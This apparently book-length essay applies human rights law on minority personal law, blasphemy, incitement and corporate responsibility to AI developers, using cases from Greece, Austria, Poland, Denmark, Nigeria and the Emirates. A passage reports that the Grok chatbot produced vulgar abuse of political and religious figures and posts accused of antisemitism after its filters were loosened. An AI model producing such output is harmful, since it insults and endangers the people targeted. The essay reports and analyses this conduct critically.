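Moustafa Molla Sali, a member of Greece's Muslim minority, made a notarized will in 2003 under the Greek Civil Code, leaving everything to his wife, Chatitze. He died in 2008. His two sisters claimed three-quarters of the property, arguing that Islamic law governed a Muslim's estate and did not allow such a will. Two Greek courts found for the widow, reasoning that her husband was as free as any other Greek to make a civil will. In 2013 Greece's highest civil court disagreed and sent the case back. The lower court then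 declared the will ineffective, and she lost the three-quarters that the sisters had claimed.

In *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018), 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for the widow, Molla Sali. They found that Greece had treated her worse because of her husband's religion, since a non-Muslim's widow would have inherited everything under the same will. The government said it was protecting the Muslim minority and keeping its treaty promises. The court answered that the treaties did not require Greece to apply sharia, and that no other European country had applied it to some of its citizens against their wishes.

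The court also explained that a state need not give a religious community its own legal regime, but if it does, it cannot force anybody into it. People have a right to *free self-identification*, which includes the right not to be treated as a member of a minority. Refusing someone the ordinary law because of her supposed membership breaches that right and discriminates against her. The court required only that a person's choice be informed.

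This is the clearest support in human rights law for an opt-out, but the person who had opted out was the husband. If he had died in 2008 without a will, his widow would have found it much harder to use the court's reasoning. The judges did not decide whether Islamic inheritance rules discriminate against women. Greece had already changed its law in January 2018, so the Civil Code now applies to Muslims' estates unless the owner declares before a notary that he wants Islamic law. A wife has no say in her husband's declaration, just as a Muslim wife in India could not use section 5 without her husband.

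*Molla Sali* is also relevant to how a developer decides which users belong to a community. A model could guess from a woman's name that she is Muslim and answer her question about inheritance with Islamic shares alone. She might be an atheist, have married under the Special Marriage Act, or want to know what the general law offers. No treaty forbids a company to make that guess, but the reasoning in *Molla Sali* also counts against it. The model can ask her which law governed the marriage, or explain both possibilities.

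### Shachar's division of authority

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar thinks an opt-out can do more than free one person from a bad rule. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she objects to making women choose between "your culture" and "your rights". She argues that a state abandons women when it leaves family law to their religious group, but that abolishing the group's law asks them to give up something they may value. A right to leave the group is no better in her view, since it puts the whole burden on the person the group has wronged.

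Shachar would divide authority within a single dispute. She separates family law's role in marking who belongs to the group, for example by deciding which marriages count, from its role in distributing property, maintenance and the care of children. The group could keep the first role and the state take the second, but neither may control both, so each needs the other to settle the whole case. At points fixed in advance, a member who gets no adequate remedy from one authority can take that part of her case to the other without leaving the group. Shachar expects this to push religious leaders towards reform, because they will lose cases and influence if women keep turning to the state.

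*Shah Bano* fits the scheme well, except that the judges interpreted the Quran themselves. Islamic law determined whether Khan had divorced his wife, and section 125 determined what he owed her. Molla Sali's dispute was about property, so the state would have had authority over it whatever her husband had written in his will. Instant divorce is harder to classify. It determines only that a marriage has ended, which would place it under the group's authority, but it can also leave a woman without a home the same day. Jewish law presents the opposite problem, because a husband can refuse the religious divorce his wife needs to remarry within the faith. She may remain unable to remarry within it even after a court has divided the couple's property fairly.

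Her expectation about reform is less secure, because group leaders can respond to competition by lobbying instead. When Indian Muslim organisations faced competition from section 125, they persuaded parliament in 1986 to remove that competition.

### Family pressure and the value of an opt-out

The usual objection to any opt-out is that a woman cannot really use it if her family and neighbours will punish her for doing so. Shah Bano's case is among the best evidence for this. In November 1985, months after she won, she put her thumbprint to an open letter rejecting the judgment as contrary to the Quran. *Shahbano* (1989), an essay by Zakia Pathak and Rajeswari Sunder Rajan, reproduces the letter. According to the letter, respected men of Indore had visited her and told her what Islamic law required. They may have persuaded her or worn her down, and an outsider cannot reliably tell which.

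After Kanakadurga and another woman entered the Sabarimala temple in January 2019, Kanakadurga's mother-in-law beat her when she returned home, and she needed a court order to get back into the house. The law can add to the risk from relatives. The Special Marriage Act requires couples to give 30 days' public notice, during which hostile relatives can find out and intervene. Partly for this reason, the Allahabad High Court let couples in Uttar Pradesh keep the notice private in 2021.

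The choice can still help women, though these cases show that it is difficult to make and, for some, impossible. The judges in *Danial Latifi* listed seven High Court decisions that had extended a husband's duty beyond iddat and four that had not. Each arose from a dispute between a divorced woman and her former husband, fought while the law was least favourable to her. A right can also help a woman who never goes to court. If a husband knows that she could win maintenance from a magistrate, he has a reason to offer a better settlement out of court, as Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued about divorce in general in 1979.

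The option should be designed to protect women from pressure. Unlike the option in section 5, it should not require the husband's consent. It should be available when the dispute arises, because a bride of 20 cannot foresee what she will need at 60, and she should not have to announce her choice to her village. The default matters most because it is the law that applies if a woman is too frightened to choose. The default is now the Civil Code in Greece and still personal law in India, although a divorced Muslim woman in India can claim under section 125 without first renouncing anything.

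Applying general law by default also has drawbacks. A devout widow who wants the Islamic shares she once would have received automatically may have to go to a notary to get them. Relatives can also pressure a widow to opt into religious law, as easily as they could pressure her not to opt out if it were the default. An official check like the one on family agreements in *Bhe* would reduce that danger.

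An AI model with separate settings for community norms and general law would have the same problem. Many women in India share a phone with a husband or in-laws, who could see which setting a woman had chosen and ask her why. If the model tells everyone about both the community's rule and the general law, she gets the information without having to choose a setting.

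## Offence to religion and freedom of expression

A widow who opts out of religious inheritance law changes which rules govern her own family's property, but a believer who wants a model to stop drawing Christians at prayer in Mecca is asking for a religious rule to govern everyone who uses the model, including people of other religions. Human rights law does not give developers a single answer to such complaints, because the UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights disagree about whether a state may punish people for offending religious feelings.

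### The UN committee on blasphemy laws

The Covenant lets states restrict expression if the restriction passes the limitation test. Article 20 also requires them to ban advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed blasphemy laws in General Comment 34, its 2011 guidance on freedom of expression. Under paragraph 48, a ban on showing disrespect for a religion is incompatible with the Covenant unless the expression amounts to incitement under article 20. Even then, the ban must pass the limitation test. It may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers, and a state may not use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or doctrine.

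Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, challenges this near-total rejection and considers public morals as a possible justification. The Covenant lists public morals as a legitimate aim, so a state whose people consider mockery of God deeply immoral has an argument based on the text. But the committee holds that a restriction based on morals must not rest on the principles of a single tradition. Few blasphemy laws could meet that condition, since their idea of what is sacred usually comes from one religion.

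General comments do not bind states, but they carry weight because the committee monitors the treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated in 2024 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

### A film in Innsbruck and a seminar in Vienna

In May 1985 an arts association in Innsbruck, Austria, announced six showings of *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film of a satirical play from 1894. The film portrays God as a senile old man who bows down to the Devil, and Jesus as mentally deficient. Viewers had to pay, and nobody under 17 could attend. After the Catholic diocese complained, a court ordered the film seized the day before the first showing, and later ordered it permanently forfeited.

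In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Austria had not violated freedom of expression. The judges said that believers must tolerate criticism and even doctrines hostile to their faith, but that speakers may have a duty to avoid expressions that are "gratuitously offensive to others" and add nothing to public debate. They treated respect for believers' feelings as one of the "rights of others" that a state may protect.

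The result depended on the margin of appreciation, the room the court leaves states to apply a right in their own way. The margin is narrow for political speech, but it was wide here because European countries have no common view of religion's place in society. The judges also thought Austrian authorities knew better than an international court what would disturb the peace in Tyrol, the region around Innsbruck, where 87 per cent of people were Catholic.

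This reasoning can give the most protection to the religion that needs it least. The three dissenters warned that banning a work in advance to protect "a powerful group in society" could damage tolerance. They also pointed out that officials who judge whether a work furthers human progress will apply their own idea of progress. Later events cast some doubt on the local authorities' judgment. A theatre in Innsbruck performed the original play in 1992, and prosecutors looked into several complaints but dropped them.

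The second Austrian case concerned a woman the court called E.S., who gave public seminars on Islam in 2009 at the education institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. About 30 people attended each one, including an undercover journalist. E.S. described the Prophet Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, who was a child according to the accounts E.S. cited, as paedophilia. Prosecutors charged her with inciting hatred. The trial court could not establish that she had meant to decry all Muslims, so it did not convict her of that charge. It convicted her of disparaging religious doctrines and fined her 480 euros.

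In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a woman who had described Muhammad's marriage to Aisha as paedophilia. It again gave national authorities wide discretion, because they could best judge which statements would threaten "religious peace" in their country. The Austrian courts had accepted her account of the marriage but not the word "paedophilia", which they took to mean a general sexual preference for children. They noted that Muhammad's first wife was 15 years older than he was. The European Court agreed that the description was a value judgment without enough factual basis.

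The ruling rests on a very narrow distinction. Austria let people condemn child marriage, including Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, but E.S. had used the word "paedophilia" in its everyday sense and the courts judged her by a clinical definition. A model that reported what the sources record about the marriage, and how Muslims and critics interpret it, would be well within what the ruling allows.

The UN committee does not allow states a margin of appreciation on freedom of expression. A state must identify the precise threat and show a "direct and immediate connection" between that threat and the expression. A general appeal to "religious peace" would be unlikely to meet this requirement. Austria has ratified both treaties, so an Austrian blasphemy conviction can comply with one and violate the other.

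The conflict is narrower than it looks, though, because the European court allowed Austria to punish E.S. but did not require it to. A state that bans incitement and tolerates mockery can comply with both treaties. The European court does say that states must ensure that religious groups can coexist peacefully. But in 1991 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the court, rejected a complaint from a British Muslim who wanted to prosecute Salman Rushdie and the publisher of *The Satanic Verses* for blasphemy, finding that freedom of religion gave him no right to do so.

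A developer can likewise refuse to produce incitement and allow mockery while staying consistent with both bodies. A developer that wants to block more can't easily rely on the margin of appreciation, because the court grants it to national authorities, who know the local situation and have a duty to consider the interests of society as a whole.

### A Polish singer's remark about the Bible

Dorota Rabczewska, a Polish pop singer known as Doda, told an interviewer in 2009 that she found scientific discoveries more convincing than the Bible, which she said was written by people "wasted from drinking wine and smoking some weed". After two readers complained, a Warsaw court fined her 5,000 zlotys (about 1,160 euros) for offending religious feelings. The fine was 50 times the legal minimum.

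In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the singer, with one judge dissenting, even though it considered her remarks frivolous and not part of a serious debate. The court still gave Poland a wide margin of appreciation but found that the Polish courts had not justified the conviction, because they had never asked whether the remarks could stir up hatred or disturb religious peace. The Austrian offence covered only insults likely to cause "justified indignation", whereas in Poland hurting someone's feelings seemed to be enough.

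Two of the judges who sided with Rabczewska wanted to go further and suggested that states should be able to restrict blasphemy only to protect public order, which would bring the court close to the UN committee's position. They observed that the interview had attracted a record number of views in a country that was 90 per cent Catholic by the government's figures, yet only two people had complained to the prosecutor.

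Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek, the dissenter, thought the recent cases might give the impression that the court protects Muslims' feelings more than those of other believers. One could reply that E.S. was speaking about a minority's religion at a political party's institute, so her words posed more risk to actual people than a singer's joke about the majority's holy book. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't make the case law consistent, because in 1994 the court counted the size of the Catholic majority in favour of the ban.

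### From defamation of religions to resolution 16/18

From the late 1990s, the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a bloc of 57 states, won majorities in the UN's political bodies for yearly resolutions against "defamation of religions". The OIC argued that Islam and other faiths needed legal protection to discourage hate crimes and discrimination against Muslims, The National reported. Critics replied that the idea gave rights to beliefs instead of people and let autocrats decide which theology was correct.

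Both sides had real concerns. In a 2005 resolution, the General Assembly expressed concern about the profiling of Muslim minorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and such profiling was happening. But a ban on defaming Islam would not have stopped an airport official from searching every passenger with a Muslim name, and it could have helped a government prosecute Muslim dissenters.

Support for the resolutions declined. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, passed one in 2009 by 23 votes to 11 with 13 abstentions, according to FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council, resolution on defamation of religions*. A year later the vote was 20 to 17. In March 2011 the OIC set the campaign aside, and the council adopted resolution 16/18 without a vote. Vatican Radio's *UN Human Rights Council approves resolution on religious tolerance* (2011) called this a switch "from protecting beliefs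 to protecting believers". The new resolution deals with stereotyping, discrimination and violence against people because of their religion. It asks states to criminalise speech only when it incites imminent violence.

*UN HRC Resolution 16-18*, by the free expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, explains the legal reason for the change, which is that rights in international law belong to people. For example, discrimination at a job interview is suffered by the believer, not the religion.

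### The Rabat threshold

If states may ban incitement but not offence, courts need a way to tell them apart. In October 2012, experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, adopted a plan of action that proposes one. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) published the plan in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The experts also urged states to repeal their blasphemy laws and wrote that freedom of religion does not include a right to a belief "free from criticism or ridicule".

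Their test for a criminal offence has six parts. The picture of a Quran with pork, which a student in India reported as harmful, illustrates the test because it can be trivial or dangerous. Suppose a student puts it in a comic about growing up in a strict family and shares the comic with 40 readers. Now suppose a party leader in another town, where mobs have attacked Muslim shops that week, posts it to 200,000 followers and calls on them to burn down a named mosque that night.

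| Factor | What a court asks | Student's comic | Party leader's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Do current events make the expression dangerous? | No recent trouble | Attacks that week |
| Speaker | What standing does the speaker have with the audience? | Little | A political leader with loyal followers |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite? Recklessness is not enough | To joke about family life | To get people to attack Muslims |
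| Content and form | How provocative and direct is it? | A joke with no call to act | A direct call for arson |
| Extent | How public is it, and how many people does it reach? | 40 readers | 200,000 followers |
| Likelihood | Is there a reasonable probability that people will act on it soon? | Almost none | High |

The comic fails all six parts of the test, so a state could not treat it as criminal incitement, however much it upset a Muslim reader. The post meets all six, so article 20 would require the state to prohibit it. Real cases are usually less clear. If a little-known preacher posted the picture with a vague remark about "sending them home", a court would have to weigh the factors against one another.

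An image generator can't apply this test well because it draws the picture before anyone publishes it. It can judge the content, but it usually knows little about the speaker or the state of the town, and nothing about how many people will see the result. It would learn much more from a request for the party leader's caption than from a request for the picture. This is a reason to refuse calls for violence every time and to be less strict about pictures that are only offensive. A social media company can apply more of the test because it can see who posted a picture and how fast it is spreading.

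The Rabat experts set this high threshold for criminal punishment. They also described expression that deserves no legal sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. A developer may reasonably have its model respond to the comic as a thoughtful editor would, perhaps mention how some readers will take it, and then help the student draw it.

### Burning the Quran

The 2011 agreement came under strain after protesters burned copies of the Quran in Sweden and Denmark in 2023. Pakistan introduced a resolution at the Human Rights Council, which adopted it on 12 July by 28 votes to 12, with seven abstentions. India, China, South Africa and Ukraine voted in favour, while the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom voted against.

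The text, the UN Human Rights Council's *Countering religious hatred constituting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2023), is inconsistent about intent. Its preamble calls for a legal ban on burning a holy book publicly and deliberately "with the intent to incite discrimination, hostility or violence", which is close to article 20. Its first operative paragraph drops the reference to intent and condemns the recent desecrations as examples of religious hatred. Humanists International's *UN passes contested resolution condemning "desecration of sacred books and religious symbols"* (2023) objected that this treats every desecration as hatred and endangers the earlier consensus. That is a fair criticism of the operative paragraph, but less so of the preamble. Someone who burns a Quran outside a mosque may well want to frighten the people inside, but an Iranian exile who burns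 one outside Iran's embassy may be protesting against a government.

Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017. On 7 December 2023, its parliament voted 94 to 77 to ban "inappropriate treatment" of a text with significant religious importance to a recognised religious community, or of an object that looks like such a text, according to the Library of Congress' *Denmark* (2023). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, DW reported.

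The government defended the law as a security measure. Ritzau's *Majority in Danish Parliament adopts ban on Quran burnings* reports that Danish police recorded 528 demonstrations with burnings of books or flags between 21 July and 28 November, and that ministers said the protests had increased the threat of terrorism. Public order is a legitimate aim under the Covenant and a better argument for the ban than hurt feelings. But the danger came largely from people who might attack Denmark in response, whereas the Rabat test concerns whether the speaker is inciting an audience to attack believers. If a threat of violence is enough to justify a ban, people who make such threats can decide what others may say. The law also protects only recognised religious communities, which is hard to reconcile with the UN committee's rule against favouring some beliefs over others.

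In May 2025, a Danish court fined a man under the law for tearing pages from an English edition of the Quran and dropping the book in a puddle during a live broadcast on an anti-Islamic party's Facebook page. The court also fined the party's leader, Rasmus Paludan, who told reporters he had appealed, according to Dawn (2025). The ban covers what a person does to a book or a lookalike object, so it probably does not cover a generated picture of a burning Quran. A developer that blocked such pictures in Denmark would then be restricting more than the law does.

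### The Turkish order against Grok

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some content from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. Authorities said Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Bianet quoted the prosecutor's statement, which named "our Prophet" as one of the targets. Bianet called the order a nationwide ban on Grok, but Reuters and Al-Monitor (2025) reported that it covered only some content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) put the number of blocked posts at about 50.

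Grok had replied with vulgar abuse when users asked it about political and religious figures. This followed an update that reportedly loosened its filters. In instructions published online, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

General Comment 34 applies different rules to insults against the president and insults against Muhammad, and Turkey would struggle to satisfy either. Insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and the committee is specifically concerned about laws that protect the honour of heads of state. Turkish law punishes insults to the president with up to four years in prison. For the posts about Muhammad, Turkey would have to show incitement, and crude replies to users who were trying to provoke the chatbot probably don't amount to that. The order's limited scope helps Turkey's case, because the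 committee says online restrictions should generally target specific content instead of whole sites or systems.

Turkey would have a better chance in the European Court of Human Rights, at least on the posts about Muhammad. In *İ.A. v. Turkey* (2005), the court voted four to three to uphold a small fine on the publisher of a novel with an abusive passage about him. The court gives states much less freedom to punish political speech, so this precedent would not help Turkey defend the block on insults to Erdoğan.

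The Rabat test also fits a chatbot poorly because it requires intent. Grok's user may have wanted to stir up hatred or to get a joke, and xAI presumably intended neither. This makes a criminal conviction difficult, but a state can remove content without convicting anyone. Austria did so in the Innsbruck case, where prosecutors dropped the charge against the cinema's manager and continued proceedings against the film.

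In the same period, Grok produced posts that drew accusations of antisemitism and of praising Adolf Hitler, and xAI took them down. Such posts attack a group of people, so human rights law gives a company a much stronger reason to remove them than to remove a crude joke about a president or a prophet.

Developers' rules mostly follow this distinction between people and beliefs. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited hateful content about protected groups. They otherwise treated no topic as off limits in itself and had no separate rule for gods or prophets. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude included one principle on respecting freedom of expression and religion, and another on preferring the answer least likely to offend a "non-western audience". These principles conflict when a user asks for a satirical drawing of Muhammad,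 and the document did not rank them. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be a presence that people of many religions would have reason to welcome, without trying to please everyone. This leaves the decision about the drawing largely to the model's judgment.

### Insults, forbidden pictures and errors

People who complain that a model has offended a religion may mean that it insulted believers, produced an image the religion forbids, or described the religion wrongly, and the law treats these three acts differently.

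Insults to believers come closest to what the law treats as harm. States must ban insults that amount to incitement, and may restrict some milder ones to protect other people's rights. The UN committee accepted Canada's decision to move a teacher who had published antisemitic writings to a job outside the classroom, because Jewish children in the school district had a right to an education free from that hostility. An ordinary rude joke about Catholics would not justify such a measure. But a model that generates thousands of such jokes for a user to send to one Catholic family is helping with harassment, and a developer can refuse on that ground without deciding whether the jokes are blasphemous.

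Drawing what a religion forbids is not a harm under the Covenant, because the prohibition applies to those who accept it. Many Muslims consider all pictures of Muhammad forbidden, but Muslim painters in Persia and the Ottoman Empire made them for centuries. The European court would let a state punish an abusive picture in some circumstances, but none of its rulings here suggests that a respectful one could be a crime. Enforcement can also catch people who never drew the Prophet. In 2025 Turkish police arrested staff of a satirical magazine over a cartoon. According to FIRE, the magazine said the character was a Muslim killed by Israeli bombing who had been given a very common name. A filter that blocks drawings of anyone called Muhammad would also wrongly block drawings of millions of other men.

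A developer can still respect the prohibition on depicting the Prophet Muhammad when doing so doesn't interfere with what the user wants. If someone asks for a scene from early Islamic history, the model could leave him out of view by default, as many film-makers do. But a student of Ottoman painting has a good reason to ask for an image that shows his face.

Describing a faith wrongly is usually not a legal harm either. The UN committee says the Covenant does not permit a general ban on erroneous opinions, and a state that punished errors about religion would first have to decide which version was correct. Turkey has moved in that direction. FIRE reported that a new law there lets the government's Presidency of Religious Affairs ban translations of the Quran that do not match what it considers the basic characteristics of Islam. The agency could use this power to ban a translation by someone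 from a minority school.

The priorities are almost reversed for a developer, because a chatbot that tells a Sikh schoolchild something false about Sikhism has failed at its job, whether or not anyone is offended. An error is more serious if it gives people a reason to fear their neighbours, as a false claim that a religion commands its followers to kill outsiders would. If a party leader spread that claim in a town where mobs were already attacking shops, it could meet the Rabat threshold even if it insulted nothing sacred.

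## Companies facing national laws that conflict with human rights: Nigeria and the Emirates

Turkey used a court order to block some of Grok's posts, but governments often expect companies to block content themselves. A company may then have to choose between breaking local law and withholding something its users have a right to read. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the closest thing to an agreed answer.

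### What the Guiding Principles ask of a company

The principles give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. The United Nations calls this responsibility a "global standard of expected conduct", which applies wherever a company operates and whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. Companies should respect at least the rights in the Covenant. A company should therefore respect freedom of expression in the United Arab Emirates, even though the country has not joined the Covenant.

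Principle 23 deals with conflicts between local law and human rights. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* reproduces it with its official commentary. It has three parts:

- A company should obey the law and respect human rights in every country where it works.
- If the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights.
- It should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a legal compliance issue, wherever it is.

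The commentary adds that local conditions can change the risks a company faces but not its responsibility. If local law makes full respect for rights impossible, the company should respect them "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show its efforts. The third part is based on companies' legal risk, since victims may sue in another country and some states can prosecute companies for international crimes.

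This guidance helps a company that wants to do the right thing, but it gives a lot of leeway to one that doesn't. Principle 23 doesn't tell a company to break the law or leave the country, and almost any concession can look like the most that was possible. *Meeting the Responsibility to Respect in Situations of Conflicting Legal Requirements* (Bersagel, 2011) describes such conflicts as both moral and legal dilemmas. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) says that, besides simply obeying, a company can comply in a different way, challenge the law in court, delay, refuse in what it calls a responsible manner, or leave.

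Governments have given companies little further help. Global NAPs reviewed 19 countries' national action plans on business and human rights and found no reference to principle 23 in 17 of them. Norway's plan is an exception. It encourages companies to contact a Norwegian embassy or the foreign ministry if local authorities demand something that seems to conflict with international guidelines.

The principles are not binding either. The United Nations separates a company's responsibility to respect rights from its legal liability, which depends mostly on national law. But a company can adopt the principles as its own policy, as Meta did in 2021, and outsiders can then judge its decisions against them.

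### A video of two beaten men in Nigeria

In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two bleeding men sitting near a pole and a rope. People around them asked questions in Igbo, one of the country's major languages. One of the men gave his name and said, apparently under duress, that he had been beaten for having sex with another man. In an English caption, the user mocked the men and called it funny that both were married.

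Nigeria criminalises same-sex relationships and restricts the work of organisations that defend gay people's rights. The video had more than 3.6 million views, and 92 users reported it, mostly for hate speech or for violence and incitement. Two moderators reviewed the reports, a third reviewed an appeal, and all three left the video up.

One of the users then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta removed the video in May 2024, after the board raised the case and about five months after it was posted. The board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa*, published later that year, overturned Meta's original decision to leave the video up.

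The moderators seem to have checked the video against only one rule, which covers claims about a private person's sexual orientation. Meta applies that rule only when the person depicted reports the post. Neither man had reported the video, so the moderators found no violation. It's a strange rule to rely on here, because a man whose attackers have just filmed him can't easily report the video to Facebook.

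Meta's failure to identify the language made matters worse. Its software classified the post as English because of the caption and sent it to English-speaking moderators. When the board asked about the case, Meta first identified the spoken Igbo as Swahili, a language from the other side of the continent. Meta did not support Igbo for routine moderation because it saw little demand, although tens of millions of people speak the language.

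The board found that the video breached four of Meta's standards:

| Standard | What it prohibits | Why the video breached it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime | Exposing alleged members of an "outing-risk group" | It showed the men's faces and gave one man's name |
| Hate Speech | Mocking victims of hate crimes | The caption made fun of men beaten for being gay |
| Violent and Graphic Content | Sadistic remarks about brutality | The caption took pleasure in their humiliation |
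| Bullying and Harassment | Mocking someone's medical condition, which includes injuries | The caption called the situation funny while their wounds were visible |

### How the board used human rights law

The board started from Guiding Principle 13, under which companies should avoid contributing to human rights abuses. It then used the six Rabat factors, which experts designed for judging criminal incitement, to decide whether a private company should remove a post. The context was dangerous, the caption suggested that the user wanted to humiliate the men, and the huge audience made it more likely that somebody would recognise the men.

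The board then applied the limitation test to Meta's ban on outing people. The ban had the legitimate aim of protecting the men's privacy, safety and perhaps their lives. Removal was necessary because no milder measure would have protected them. A warning screen, for example, would still let anyone who clicked through see their faces.

The public rule was unclear because only Meta's internal guidance explained that "outing-risk groups" included gay people in countries where exposure is dangerous. A state that restricted speech under such an unclear law would normally fail the limitation test for that reason alone. The board nevertheless held that removing the video was consistent with the Covenant, and recommended that Meta publish examples of the groups covered. The ruling was lenient to Meta, but a stricter one would have harmed the two men because of the company's poor drafting.

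The board treated the criminalisation of same-sex relationships as a reason to protect the men more. Exposing a gay man does more damage in a country where the police may arrest him and his neighbours may attack him. A developer that used national law to define harm could easily conclude the opposite, and have its model treat the video as evidence of a crime by the two men. By the board's reasoning, a developer should be especially careful to stop its model from guessing whether a man in a Nigerian photograph is gay, or from helping someone write a caption that exposes him.

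The figures also show the risk of relying on a community to identify harm. About one user reported the video for every 39,000 views. Most people never report anything, so this doesn't mean the other viewers approved. But a developer that trained a filter on user reports would have had very little signal from a video that put two men's lives at risk, and the three moderators would have labelled it harmless.

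Meta did not have to break Nigerian law to remove the video, because beating people is a crime in Nigeria. A court order to take down a Facebook group in which gay Nigerians share the names of sympathetic lawyers would be a harder case. Research for the board found that people in countries with restrictive laws use Facebook groups in this way, sometimes anonymously. If Meta received such an order, Principle 23 would require it to look for a way to keep some of that help available, but the board's decision about the video doesn't say how far Meta should go.

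### OpenAI's localisation policy

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI set out its policy on localisation, which means adapting a model to a country's language, law and culture. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Using a local curriculum raises no obvious conflict with human rights, but governments may also want a model to follow their restrictions on speech.

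OpenAI applies some rules, which it calls red lines, to every deployment, including its partnerships with governments. It will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, and uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Its last red line is to protect people's privacy when they use AI.

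OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to reliable information that is critical to their safety. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It will also identify any added information.

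The promise about the balance of facts is hard to reconcile with legally required omissions. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that localisation should never override its more binding rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement leaves out this exception but still provides for omissions required by law, so the exception seems to apply in practice.

Suppose a user in Dubai asks why Ahmed Mansoor is in prison. In 2018, a court sentenced Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, to ten years over posts it considered insulting to the state. A balanced answer would give both the charges and the criticism of the trial. If the law made ChatGPT leave out the criticism, the user would get a notice that the answer was incomplete, but the answer would still give only the government's side.

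### The version for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42 to build a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the Emirati president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's own use.

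Unnamed sources also told Albergotti that the version would suit the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One, who had worked on it, said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI and G42 had not settled the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the version "may" have content restrictions. The report is good evidence of what the partners were discussing in February, but not of what they eventually built.

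Emirati consumers would keep the global version of ChatGPT, with changes where local law prohibited certain content and notices telling users about those changes. Albergotti illustrated this with a hypothetical country that might ban the promotion of LGBTQ+ content in the future, where a user who asks about gay rights would learn that the request violates the law. The example does not describe how ChatGPT behaves in the Emirates.

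The government version matters more because most of OpenAI's promises may not cover it. The rules on localisation and notices are for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged outside developers and organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, but did not require it. A ministry's chatbot would still be subject to the red lines on persecution, manipulation and privacy, but it might not have to tell a civil servant that an answer was incomplete.

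OpenAI's rules also let outside developers change a model's point of view. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) classes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages (instructions it gives the model behind the scenes) to compromise objectivity in its consumer products. That promise would not cover such instructions from a government customer in its own product.

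Some reasons for this flexibility are innocent. A ministry's press office writes in support of government policy, and an AI model that helps it do so deceives nobody if readers know who published the text. A chatbot that gives pupils the same slant when they ask about their country's history is much more worrying, because they may take it for a neutral teacher.

The partnership has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. One agreement supports a project in which OpenAI's models check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule. Separately, OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary agreed to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools for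 five years.

Checking food permits raises few concerns about free expression, but the five-year agreement could raise many, depending on what the models are allowed to tell pupils and officials. It is unclear whether the agreement includes the version that Semafor described. OpenAI has also updated the Model Spec since February. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes on 18 August 2026 to the rules about teenagers, false premises and a model's limits, among other things, but don't mention any changes to localisation.

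### What other developers promise

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. This rule extends further than OpenAI's promise in one respect, because it applies whatever a business customer instructs and so would cover a ministry's chatbot as well as a consumer app. But it gives users less detail than OpenAI promises, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. The constitution also says Claude should value checks on power even where the law doesn't require them, which gives the model a reason not to treat every legal order as legitimate.

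Google's published commitment is more general. In its 2018 AI principles, Google ruled out technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2025 it dropped the list of applications it would not pursue and instead promised oversight and due diligence in line with the same legal and human rights principles. A user in Dubai can't tell from that promise what Gemini will leave out. Google also publishes the number of removal requests it receives from each government for its older services, and it would be useful to do the same for chatbots.

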